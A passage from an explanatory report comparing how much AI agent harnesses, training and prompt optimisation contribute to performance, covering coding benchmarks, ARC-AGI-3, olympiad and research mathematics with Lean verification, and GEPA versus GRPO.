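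Forty-five tasks are too few to measure a small difference in pass rates, so Liu and Han ran four of the models on another 445 tasks from the same benchmark. Claude Code adds about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions to every call, and mini-SWE-agent adds about 800. On average across the four models, pass rates in the two harnesses differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

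One of their results shows that a single run can mislead. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the 445 tasks, its scores differed by at most 0.2 points across the harnesses. On the rerun, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a statistically significant gap that would have suggested a harness effect if this had been the only run. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

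Liu and Han found some large effects, but none that held for every model. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 tasks, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses, probably because Claude Code prompts the model to continue when its response reaches the maximum length and OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended because a response was too long, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit helped, but not by enough to rule out chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

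Costs differed more, and they also depended on the model. GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, though Claude Code brought no detectable gain in repairs. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. A lighter harness isn't always cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Because every step sends the whole history again, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens even though its instructions were the shortest.

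*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result on a newer benchmark. Over 642 tasks, the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The model's share was small partly because the comparison included only three models, but it was still nine times the harness's. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in the Pi harness, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every harness.

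*GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can program the rules of video games, is an exception. Every model it tested in several harnesses solved the most tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. This included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which did better there than in OpenAI's own harness. Harnesses may therefore matter more for some kinds of programming than for the repairs in SWE-bench, and the developer's own harness isn't always the best one for its model.

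### Native harnesses against a bare shell

A native harness is one a developer builds for its own models. Ramp, which sells software for managing business spending, compared native harnesses with a generic one that offered only a shell. According to InstaLILY, which also tests agents on its own code, Ramp built its private benchmark from its own codebase. Models are therefore unlikely to have seen the solutions in training.

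The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, reanalysed Ramp's results in November. He compared the change in each model's score with its place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks. These are the three largest losses and the three smallest:

| Model | Index | Native harness | Shell only | Change in points |
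|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across all 13 models, those with a higher index tended to lose less when they moved to the plain shell, as Brown would expect, but the evidence is weak. If there were no relationship, a trend at least this strong would still appear about one time in twenty (p = 0.051). The index accounted for only 30% of the variation in the losses (R² = 0.304).

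The exceptions are large. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. GPT-6 Luna's index is half of Terra's, yet it also lost 9.8 points. General ability therefore can't fully explain the losses. The data also come from a single point in time, so they don't show whether the losses shrink from one generation of a model to the next, as Brown's argument requires.

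The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. Terra scored 2.6 points higher than Opus 5.5 when each model ran in its native harness, but 10.6 points lower when both had only a shell. On these results, a company would choose Terra if it planned to use the developer's own product, and Opus if it planned to write its own minimal loop.

### When the harness controls the model's memory

Harnesses make a much larger difference when the history of a task doesn't fit in the context window, or when the harness throws part of it away. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested one model with two ways of handling a growing history. The control harness kept the full conversation and stopped when the window was full. The other began shortening old tool outputs once the prompt reached half the window. It kept the newest four outputs complete and only the beginning and end of older ones.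 In one run, it cut a 26,684-character output to 512 characters. It also detected when the model was repeating a failed command and prompted it to try something else.

Lewis ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with three context window sizes, comparing a control harness with a version that managed the history. With 20,480 tokens, the control solved 43 tasks and the other version solved 72. With 43,008 tokens, they solved 76 and 87. With 262,144 tokens, which almost no run filled, they solved 102 and 101. A larger window and history management were therefore partial substitutes. The control solved 59 fewer tasks with the smallest window than with the largest, and managing the history recovered about half of that loss.

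The same settings also helped three other open-weight models in the smallest window. Devstral, for example, went from 22 solved tasks to 53. In the large window, one sign of a benefit came from FeatureBench, a harder benchmark. The share of target tests that passed rose from 23.9% to 30.7%, although the number of fully solved tasks stayed at 5.

The control version was easy to beat because it stopped as soon as the window was full. Production harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode already shorten the history automatically, as SWE-agent did in 2024. The version with shortening used about twice as many tokens on the 169 tasks in the smallest window, mainly because it could keep working after the control version had stopped. Lewis ran each model only once per version, so the small differences he found could be noise. But a difference of 29 tasks out of 169 is much larger than the variation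 Liu and Han found between reruns.

The largest gap comes from a test of game-playing, not coding. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple, unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's best scores in two harnesses. It scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, the same kind of shortening that Codex applies to a long history. There the model scored 99.9%, at a lower total cost.

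Those two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. When the harness discarded the results of that thinking, raising reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased the score from 35.2% to 62.7%. When the harness kept them, the same change increased the score only from 96.7% to 98.6%.

OpenAI had already described the cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and brief notes. As the history grew, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output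 tokens.

According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, newspapers compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In a fair comparison, with both models in that harness, the newer model, Astra, scored 62.7%, about 55 points more than Sol. Changing Astra's harness added about 37 more points. Neither the newer model nor the change of harness produced a score close to 100% on its own.

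The better harness contains no procedures for playing games, no knowledge of them, and no added checks. It only keeps what the model has already worked out, which is close to the thin wrapper that Boris Cherny describes. Supporters of harnesses can cite this as a case where software outside the weights was worth more than a third of the total score, but it is stronger evidence of the harm a harness can do by discarding information than of the value of elaborate engineering.

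### Models trained inside one harness

OpenAI says the gap also arises because it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so a harness without these features puts the model in conditions it wasn't trained for. In any comparison between a native and a generic harness, the model may therefore do better in the native one because that harness is well designed or because the model was trained in it.

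Thangarajah and colleagues measured how much practice can matter. They took open-weight models that other groups had fine-tuned on transcripts of successful repairs, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses. The table shows one of these models before and after training on transcripts from OpenHands, a popular open-source harness:

| Share of tasks solved | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
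|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| After this training | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Gain in points | 24.5 | 19.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

The training improved the model in every harness tested, but the gain was nearly four times as large in OpenHands as in mini-SWE-agent. Another model, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, solved 52.6% of tasks in OpenHands but only 8.4% in OpenCode, down from its predecessor's 18.4%, because OpenCode couldn't parse its new tool-call format.

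Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence between harnesses, but their figures support only the weaker claim that fine-tuning widens it. Before fine-tuning, SWE-Lego's predecessor already fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, a larger proportional drop than in the last row of solved tasks above. A bare shell is harder for a weak model to use, whether or not the model has been trained in another harness. Training in several formats doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1, which was trained on a mixture of formats, scored about 50% in both OpenHands and Claude Code but 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

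These findings make Ramp's figures harder to interpret. Terra's loss of 9.8 points could mean that OpenAI's harness supplies something useful, or that OpenAI trained the model so closely around its own tools that it handles a plain shell badly. Opus 5.5 may do well with a shell because it is more capable, or because Anthropic trained it more on shell use. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train copies of the same model in different harnesses and test every copy in all of them, which outsiders can't do with closed models.

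Liu and Han found little sign that models do better in their native harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the easier tasks it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but the difference wasn't significant after Liu and Han corrected for the number of comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better in DeepSeek's own harness than in the other three. But Liu and Han tested no OpenAI models, and two of the three largest losses in Ramp's data were for OpenAI models. The two sources agree that Opus 5.5, the only model for which both report scores, doesn't need its native harness.

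### A strong model and a cheap one with the same harness

Most of these experiments compare one general-purpose harness with another. A team can also build a harness for a particular job, with a specification of what the software must do and automatic checks that run while the agent works. In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026), the software engineer Naresh Jain tested such a harness. Jain, who founded Specmatic, a maker of tools for testing software against specifications, expected the harness to make the agent more reliable and save tokens.

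The agents had to build a web service that receives product searches, passes requests to an ordering system and publishes a message after each successful search. Every agent received a detailed written brief. The agents with the harness also received formal specifications, worked examples and tools for checking their work against them. After an agent finished, a separate program ran 178 acceptance tests that neither group had seen, and the service had to pass all of them. Jain repeated this ten times for each condition.

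GPT-6 Sol passed all ten runs with the harness and all ten without it. The harness raised the average cost of a run from $0.41 to $2.68, the average time from about 7 minutes to 20, and the number of tokens used more than tenfold. For GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, the harness raised the number of successful runs from three to ten. It also made Luna slower and more expensive, but a Luna run with the harness cost $0.27, a third less than a Sol run without it.

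If the harness had made no difference to Luna, a split as uneven as three passes against ten would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. The evidence that Luna with the harness is as reliable as Sol is weaker. A system that fails one time in five would pass ten runs in a row about 11% of the time, so ten passes can't show that failures are rare.

Luna had nearly succeeded without help. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a summary of the experiment written by an AI agent, reports that even its rejected services passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. They failed on details that had to match other software exactly. In some runs the service returned an error for a delayed order when it should have returned a link for checking the order later. In others it added an unexpected header to a message, or looked for a password under the wrong name. So the harness made Luna more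 reliable at a task it could already do.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the harness helped, because Jain always supplied the specifications and examples together with the tests. The specifications and examples gave Luna information, while the tests gave it feedback on its work. If most of the improvement came from the specifications, a team could get much of the benefit by adding them to the prompt. The experiment also covers only one new service with an unusually detailed brief, and both models ran at low reasoning effort. Sol might have needed the harness for a harder task.

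Three months earlier, Martin Fowler's *Fragments* (2026) had reported that harnesses reduce token use and make weaker models useful. Jain's results with Luna support the claim about weaker models, but his harness increased token use for both models. A team can find out whether its model needs a harness by running it several times without one and counting the failures. For a model that passes every time, Jain now recommends running the acceptance tests once at the end instead of checking throughout, although he hasn't yet measured how well that works.

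## Mathematical proofs: search moves into the model, checking stays outside

Acceptance tests such as Jain's cover only the cases someone thought to test. Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, is useful for comparing designs because several very different AI systems have attempted it. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, worth seven points each, and must prove their answers.

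### AlphaProof's search in Lean

In 2024 Google DeepMind attempted the contest with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a programming language called Lean. A Lean proof begins with a goal, the statement to prove, and the author works on it with commands called tactics. For example, one tactic splits the goal "P and Q" into two goals, P and Q. The tactics build a complete record of the argument, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step in this record is invalid. The tactics can therefore come from an unreliable source, such as a neural network that often guesses wrong. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but the proof then counts as incomplete.

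*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, which combines a network of 3 billion weights with a tree search. The network takes in the current goals and outputs several tactics to try, with an estimate of how many steps remain. The search, which is ordinary software outside the network, runs the tactics in Lean, collects the new goals, and mostly explores the branches with the best estimates. The team trained the network by RL on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had produced from about a million problems written in ordinary language. Lean had to verify each proof or disproof, so the network couldn't earn a reward with a plausible but invalid argument.

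This training replaced a lot of search. With only 300 search steps per problem, the final network solved about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems, a rate earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more search. Extra search still helped the final network, which solved 33.2% of the problems with two minutes per problem on one of Google's TPU chips and 43.7% with twelve hours.

For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated simpler or more general variants, trained on them with RL, and then returned to the original. This raised the score to 58.3%, using an average of 500 chip-days per problem. AlphaProof thus used training to spend more computation on a single request, which is usually done with a harness.

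At the 2024 contest, AlphaProof solved three problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth, for a combined score of 28 out of 42, one point below a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that one solution took minutes and the others up to three days. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language by hand. When a problem asked for an unknown answer, another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generated hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

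### Gold-level proofs in ordinary language

A year later, Google DeepMind did without Lean and the human translators. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that an advanced version of Gemini worked directly from the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. It solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The contest's coordinators graded the proofs.

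An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35 points on the 2025 problems. According to The Decoder, it kept to the contest's time limits and had no internet access or tools. OpenAI recruited three former medallists to grade its proofs, so its score isn't official.

Both companies credit advances in RL. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying the team hadn't relied on a narrow method built for this task. Models that explore possible arguments in their own chain of thought beat a system with a specialised search and a formal language, which is close to what Sutton's essay predicts.

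But neither score measures what a model can do in a single ordinary call. Gemini ran in a mode called Deep Think, which explores several solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. Luong and Lockhart don't say whether the trained model does this by itself or software around it merges the attempts. They also gave the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on Olympiad questions. OpenAI's model used a large amount of computation during the test.

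People still had to read the models' proofs to find out whether they were correct. OpenAI's model gave proofs for five of the six problems and no answer to the sixth. Its developers told Scientific American that they considered the missing answer progress against hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

### A loop of solving, criticising and revising

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reached a similar level with publicly available models, which they did not train further. Their harness calls one model many times, with different prompts for writing proofs and for criticising them.

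The first call prompts the model for a rigorous proof, or for partial results if it can't find a complete one. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it nearly always used them all on this first draft. A second call prompts it to review and improve the draft, which gives it up to 32,768 more reasoning tokens.

The harness then calls the model as a verifier, instructing it to check the proof step by step and report faults without repairing them. The verifier's prompt distinguishes critical errors from justification gaps. A critical error, such as concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D, breaks the argument. With 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, this would mean that 2 > 4. A justification gap is a step that may be true but needs a better argument. An optional call removes mistaken complaints from the report. The model then revises the proof, and the verifier starts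 again.

The harness accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times. Suppose the verifier overlooks a certain fatal error in one reading out of five. If the readings were independent, the error would get through all five with probability

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about three times in ten thousand. But the readings come from the same weights that produced the proof, so an error that the verifier misses once may be one that it misses every time. Repetition also makes it easier to reject good work. A correct proof that passes each reading 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. Huang and Yang say that the verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they didn't measure how often.

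With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the loop solved five of the six problems. Huang and Yang compare this with results from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics contests. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and choose its best one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. So a model seems to solve more problems by criticizing and revising its work than by choosing among many separate attempts.

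How much they achieve is less certain. Huang and Yang repeated the whole loop until it produced a correct solution, and they didn't match its computation to that of the 32 attempts. Their first solutions to two problems also relied on hints to use induction for one and analytic geometry for the other. They later solved both without hints, using more computation.

A second contest gives better evidence because the problems were new and outsiders ran the test. MathArena ran Huang and Yang's published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after they had released it. With the same weights, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% in the loop. Among the 434 human contestants, these scores would have ranked 92nd and third. However, the loop again used more computation.

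In the summer of 2025, a harness could bring a public model to about the level that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reached with new training. The harness couldn't solve the sixth problem with any of the three models. Gemini's attempt falsely assumed that every tile in a grid had to lie entirely in one of two regions, and the rest of the proof depended on that assumption.

### QED-Nano: training first, then a harness

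Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, measured the effects of both approaches on one small model. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which has 4 billion weights, on proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a model about 170 times larger. They then applied RL, with a second model grading each proof from 0 to 7 against a marking scheme for that problem. Finally, they ran the trained model in a harness.

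The harness, called Recursive Self-Aggregation, first has the model write a pool of separate proofs. In each later round, the model writes new proofs by merging several that the harness draws at random from the pool. Finally, the model compares the remaining proofs in pairs, keeping the better of each pair until one is left. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports that one run takes 39 calls and about 1.5 million tokens, and describes such a run as far too long to distil into a model.

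The first two benchmarks in the table grade complete proofs, and the third grades only final answers:

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After fine-tuning and RL | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| Trained model in the harness | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |

On IMO-ProofBench, training added 19.6 points and the harness another 16.9. Training also added more than the harness on the other two benchmarks (25.4 points compared with 17.7, and 11.7 compared with 9.0). With both training and the harness, the small model roughly matched the large one that had supplied its examples.

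These figures don't fully separate the effect of training from that of the harness, because the table has no row for the original model in the harness. The harness might have helped that model less, since merging proofs works only if some of them contain useful parts. Training can also prepare a model for a harness. During RL, Qu and colleagues had the model work in rounds, each starting from a summary of its progress. On a single attempt, this version did about as well as one trained by ordinary RL, but it improved more when both could continue over several rounds.

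Developers pay for training once, but they pay for the harness every time they use it. It raised the average number of tokens per problem from about 94,000 to more than 2 million. Qu and colleagues estimate that the complete system is still at least three times cheaper to run than Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 58.7% on IMO-ProofBench, because each token from such a small model costs little.

A harness designed for proofs can also lower a model's score on other tasks. DeepSeek's proof harness lowered QED-Nano's score on IMO-AnswerBench from 66.3% to 58.3%. Following its prompts, the harness rejects solutions that skip details, though these often reach the right answer. The same harness raised the score of another model, GPT-OSS-20B, from 61.5% to 69.8%.

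Gemini 3 Pro graded these proofs, and an experienced human evaluator who reviewed a sample agreed with it on most problems. The main exception was a 2025 Olympiad problem, for which QED-Nano produced a proof in a harness. The human judged the proof incorrect because it contained an algebraic error and too many gaps. Both the harness's own checks and the grading model gave these faults less weight.

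### From contest problems to research

Contest problems have known solutions, and graders can read six proofs in an afternoon, but research problems have no answer key. OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

Aletheia, Google DeepMind's system for research mathematics, puts a harness around Deep Think. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it generates, verifies and corrects a proof in a loop, much as Huang and Yang's harness does. It also searches the web to confirm that the theorems it cites exist, and it checks complicated expressions with outside computing tools. Aletheia has produced whole papers this way. Deep Think needed little help with contest problems but has a harness again for harder ones, as the Anthropic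 engineer who simplified the coding harness would expect. Better search doesn't remove the loop's remaining weakness, which is that it depends on a model to judge whether an argument is valid.

Lean can check a proof if someone translates all of it into Lean's formal language, and models now do much of this translation. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini Deep Think wrote the proof of a result about the equations of plasma physics, and Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean under a mathematician's supervision. According to the paper, Lean's kernel, the program that checks each step, guarantees that the proof is correct, which neither model could do.

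### What a Lean check guarantees

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, how long it is, or whether anyone understands it. But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

Take the twin prime conjecture, an unsolved problem. It claims that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, such as 11 and 13. These two lines look like reasonable ways to write it in Lean:

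`∀ N, ∃ p, p > N ∧ Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)`

`∀ N, ∃ p, p > N → Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)`

The first line is the conjecture that for every whole number N, there is a p greater than N such that p and p + 2 are both prime. The second line replaces one "and" with an arrow meaning "if … then", so it requires only some p such that, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are prime. The number 0 always works because it is never greater than N, so the condition never applies. Lean would accept a proof of the second line in a few words, without any "sorry", but the conjecture would still be unsolved.

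Mistranslated statements do little damage in training. Hubert and colleagues point out that such a statement is still a valid exercise, since AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it whatever it was supposed to mean. For the contest itself, experts wrote the statements.

A reader also has to check the definitions behind a statement, because a wrong definition can make a theorem trivial. Lean allows authors to add their own axioms, so a reader should check which axioms a proof uses. These checks are usually much less work than checking the argument. A formal proof of several thousand lines may have a statement of only a few lines, although the definitions for a new area of research can be long.

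OpenAI relied on such proofs in August 2026, when it announced solutions or major progress on ten well-known open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry" and concluded that every step was fully verified. That is good evidence that the steps are correct, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the model stated the right theorems. A model that translates its own work could carry the same misunderstanding into both the English and Lean versions.

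A Lean proof can show that a result is true, but not that it is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions that the list's owner didn't know about.

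### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI didn't release the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much of a harness the model had while it searched.

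The company supplied Lean proofs for many of the results and warned that the others might contain errors. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had been formalised.

Errors appeared almost at once. Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research, reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problem in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts.

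Lean would typically catch a wrong sign in the middle of an argument, because the next step would no longer follow. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, changing statements, hypotheses and citations as well as proofs. Lean would catch an invalid proof, but it can't detect a wrong citation or a hypothesis that changes the intended theorem. The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. This isn't an estimate of the error rate, since nobody has reported a complete review and some revisions may have been minor.

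Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs, which are the majority. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release hasn't endorsed the findings.

Another model is a poor substitute for these checks. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release. Its answer was that at least one of the high-profile results was "a serious hallucination" and should not be cited without a full expert audit. That answer could be right or could itself be a hallucination, and only a formal check or a careful human reading would settle the question.

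The bottleneck is the time people have to read proofs. The same mathematician's senior colleague looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean proof of such a paper's result at least lets experts trust it while they try to understand the argument, which they would otherwise have to reconstruct before knowing whether it deserves the effort.

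Formalisation takes time too, but perhaps less than finding the proof. Mint reports that the search for OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying the result took 17. If that ratio is typical, OpenAI could have formalised many more of its October results before publishing them. Sutherland has also asked the company to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve.

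## Rewriting prompts or updating weights on the same tasks

The systems that attempted the Olympiad differed in model, budget and harness, so we can't tell from their scores how much each contributed. A cleaner test starts with the same model and tasks, and compares rewriting the prompts in the harness with changing the model's weights. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *GEPA* and concluded that rewriting prompts can beat reinforcement learning with far fewer rollouts. Their co-author Matei Zaharia wrote the essay that popularised compound AI systems, so the result suits a view he already held.

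### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA is a program that improves prompts without changing the model's weights. For example, in a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice, the initial prompt for the second search is a one-line instruction to write a query using the question and a summary of the first search's results.

GEPA runs the system on three training questions and keeps the full record of prompts, reasoning and queries. A feedback program adds a score and a written comment, which for this task lists the documents the system should have found but didn't. A language model then reads the records, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt. GEPA reruns the same three questions with the new prompt. If the score rises, GEPA adds the prompt to a pool of candidates and tests it on 300 validation questions.

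For GPT-4.1 Mini, the one-line prompt grew into a page of instructions that tell the model to search for what is still missing instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the query should name the region.

GEPA picks prompts to rewrite in proportion to the number of validation questions on which each scores best. If prompt A is the best on three questions and prompt B is the best on only one, which A gets wrong, GEPA rewrites A 75% of the time and B 25%. A search that kept only the prompt with the best average would discard B, along with whatever instructions helped it on that question. On four tasks, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always rewriting the prompt with the best average. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with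 the best validation average.

### How GRPO updates the weights

The rival method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Its original version divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation s of the group's rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

In the earlier bug example, two of eight rollouts succeed, so the average reward is 0.25 and s = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one rollout succeeds, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so dividing by s gives rare successes more weight.

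The training program then adjusts the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over all tokens:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip limits ρ to a narrow range around 1, so raising a good token's probability beyond that range in one update brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has drifted from its original version, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Older methods train a second network to estimate how good each situation is. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that GRPO uses the group average instead, which reduces the compute needed for training.

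A group in which every rollout fails still gives no signal from the reward, and such groups are common on hard tasks. A model that succeeds 5% of the time fails all eight attempts in a group with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Groups also take a lot of time and compute when training agents, because each rollout can be a long session in its own container and, as *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) points out, the program has to wait for the whole group to finish.

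GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the model writes a good first query and a bad second one, and the answer is wrong, GRPO makes both queries less likely. A model that reads the record can identify the second query as the only one that needs to change. This is the main reason to expect GEPA to learn more from each rollout.

### Results on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two methods on six benchmarks using Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. HotpotQA asks questions that require information from several documents, and HoVer requires finding the evidence for a claim. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as using a word at least three times. In PUPA, a trusted model must get help from an untrusted one without leaking personal details. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math test mathematics. They gave GRPO 24,000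 rollouts for each task.

| Task | Original score | After GRPO | After GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average and GRPO gained 3.7. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two search tasks, HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA's leads are far too large to be chance with 300 test questions each. On the other four tasks, GEPA's average lead is only about 0.65 points. The lead on LiveBench-Math is about one question, and GRPO's six-point lead on AIME-2025 is also weak evidence because that test has only 30 questions.

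The paper's best-known claim is that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But the search continued to 3,593 rollouts, and nobody could know which prompt was best until it ended. Counting all the rollouts in each run, GEPA used about a sixth as many as GRPO on average. It used most of them to measure candidate prompts and learned from only hundreds of them.

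### Whether reinforcement learning had a fair chance

On both search tasks, GEPA received feedback that named the missing documents, while GRPO received only a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that more detailed feedback may improve a search whether its results end up in prompts or in weights. GEPA's largest leads may therefore be due as much to detailed feedback as to rewriting prompts.

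The RL baseline was also modest. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and tried several values of the main settings by hand. Training ran for 500 steps, each with 12 rollouts on each of four examples. They report that they accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update, which means the weights changed only 25 times if those were training steps, or about 1,200 times if they were single rollouts. After all 24,000 rollouts, the HotpotQA score had risen by one point and the IFBench score had fallen slightly, which suggests that the training hardly worked on those tasks.

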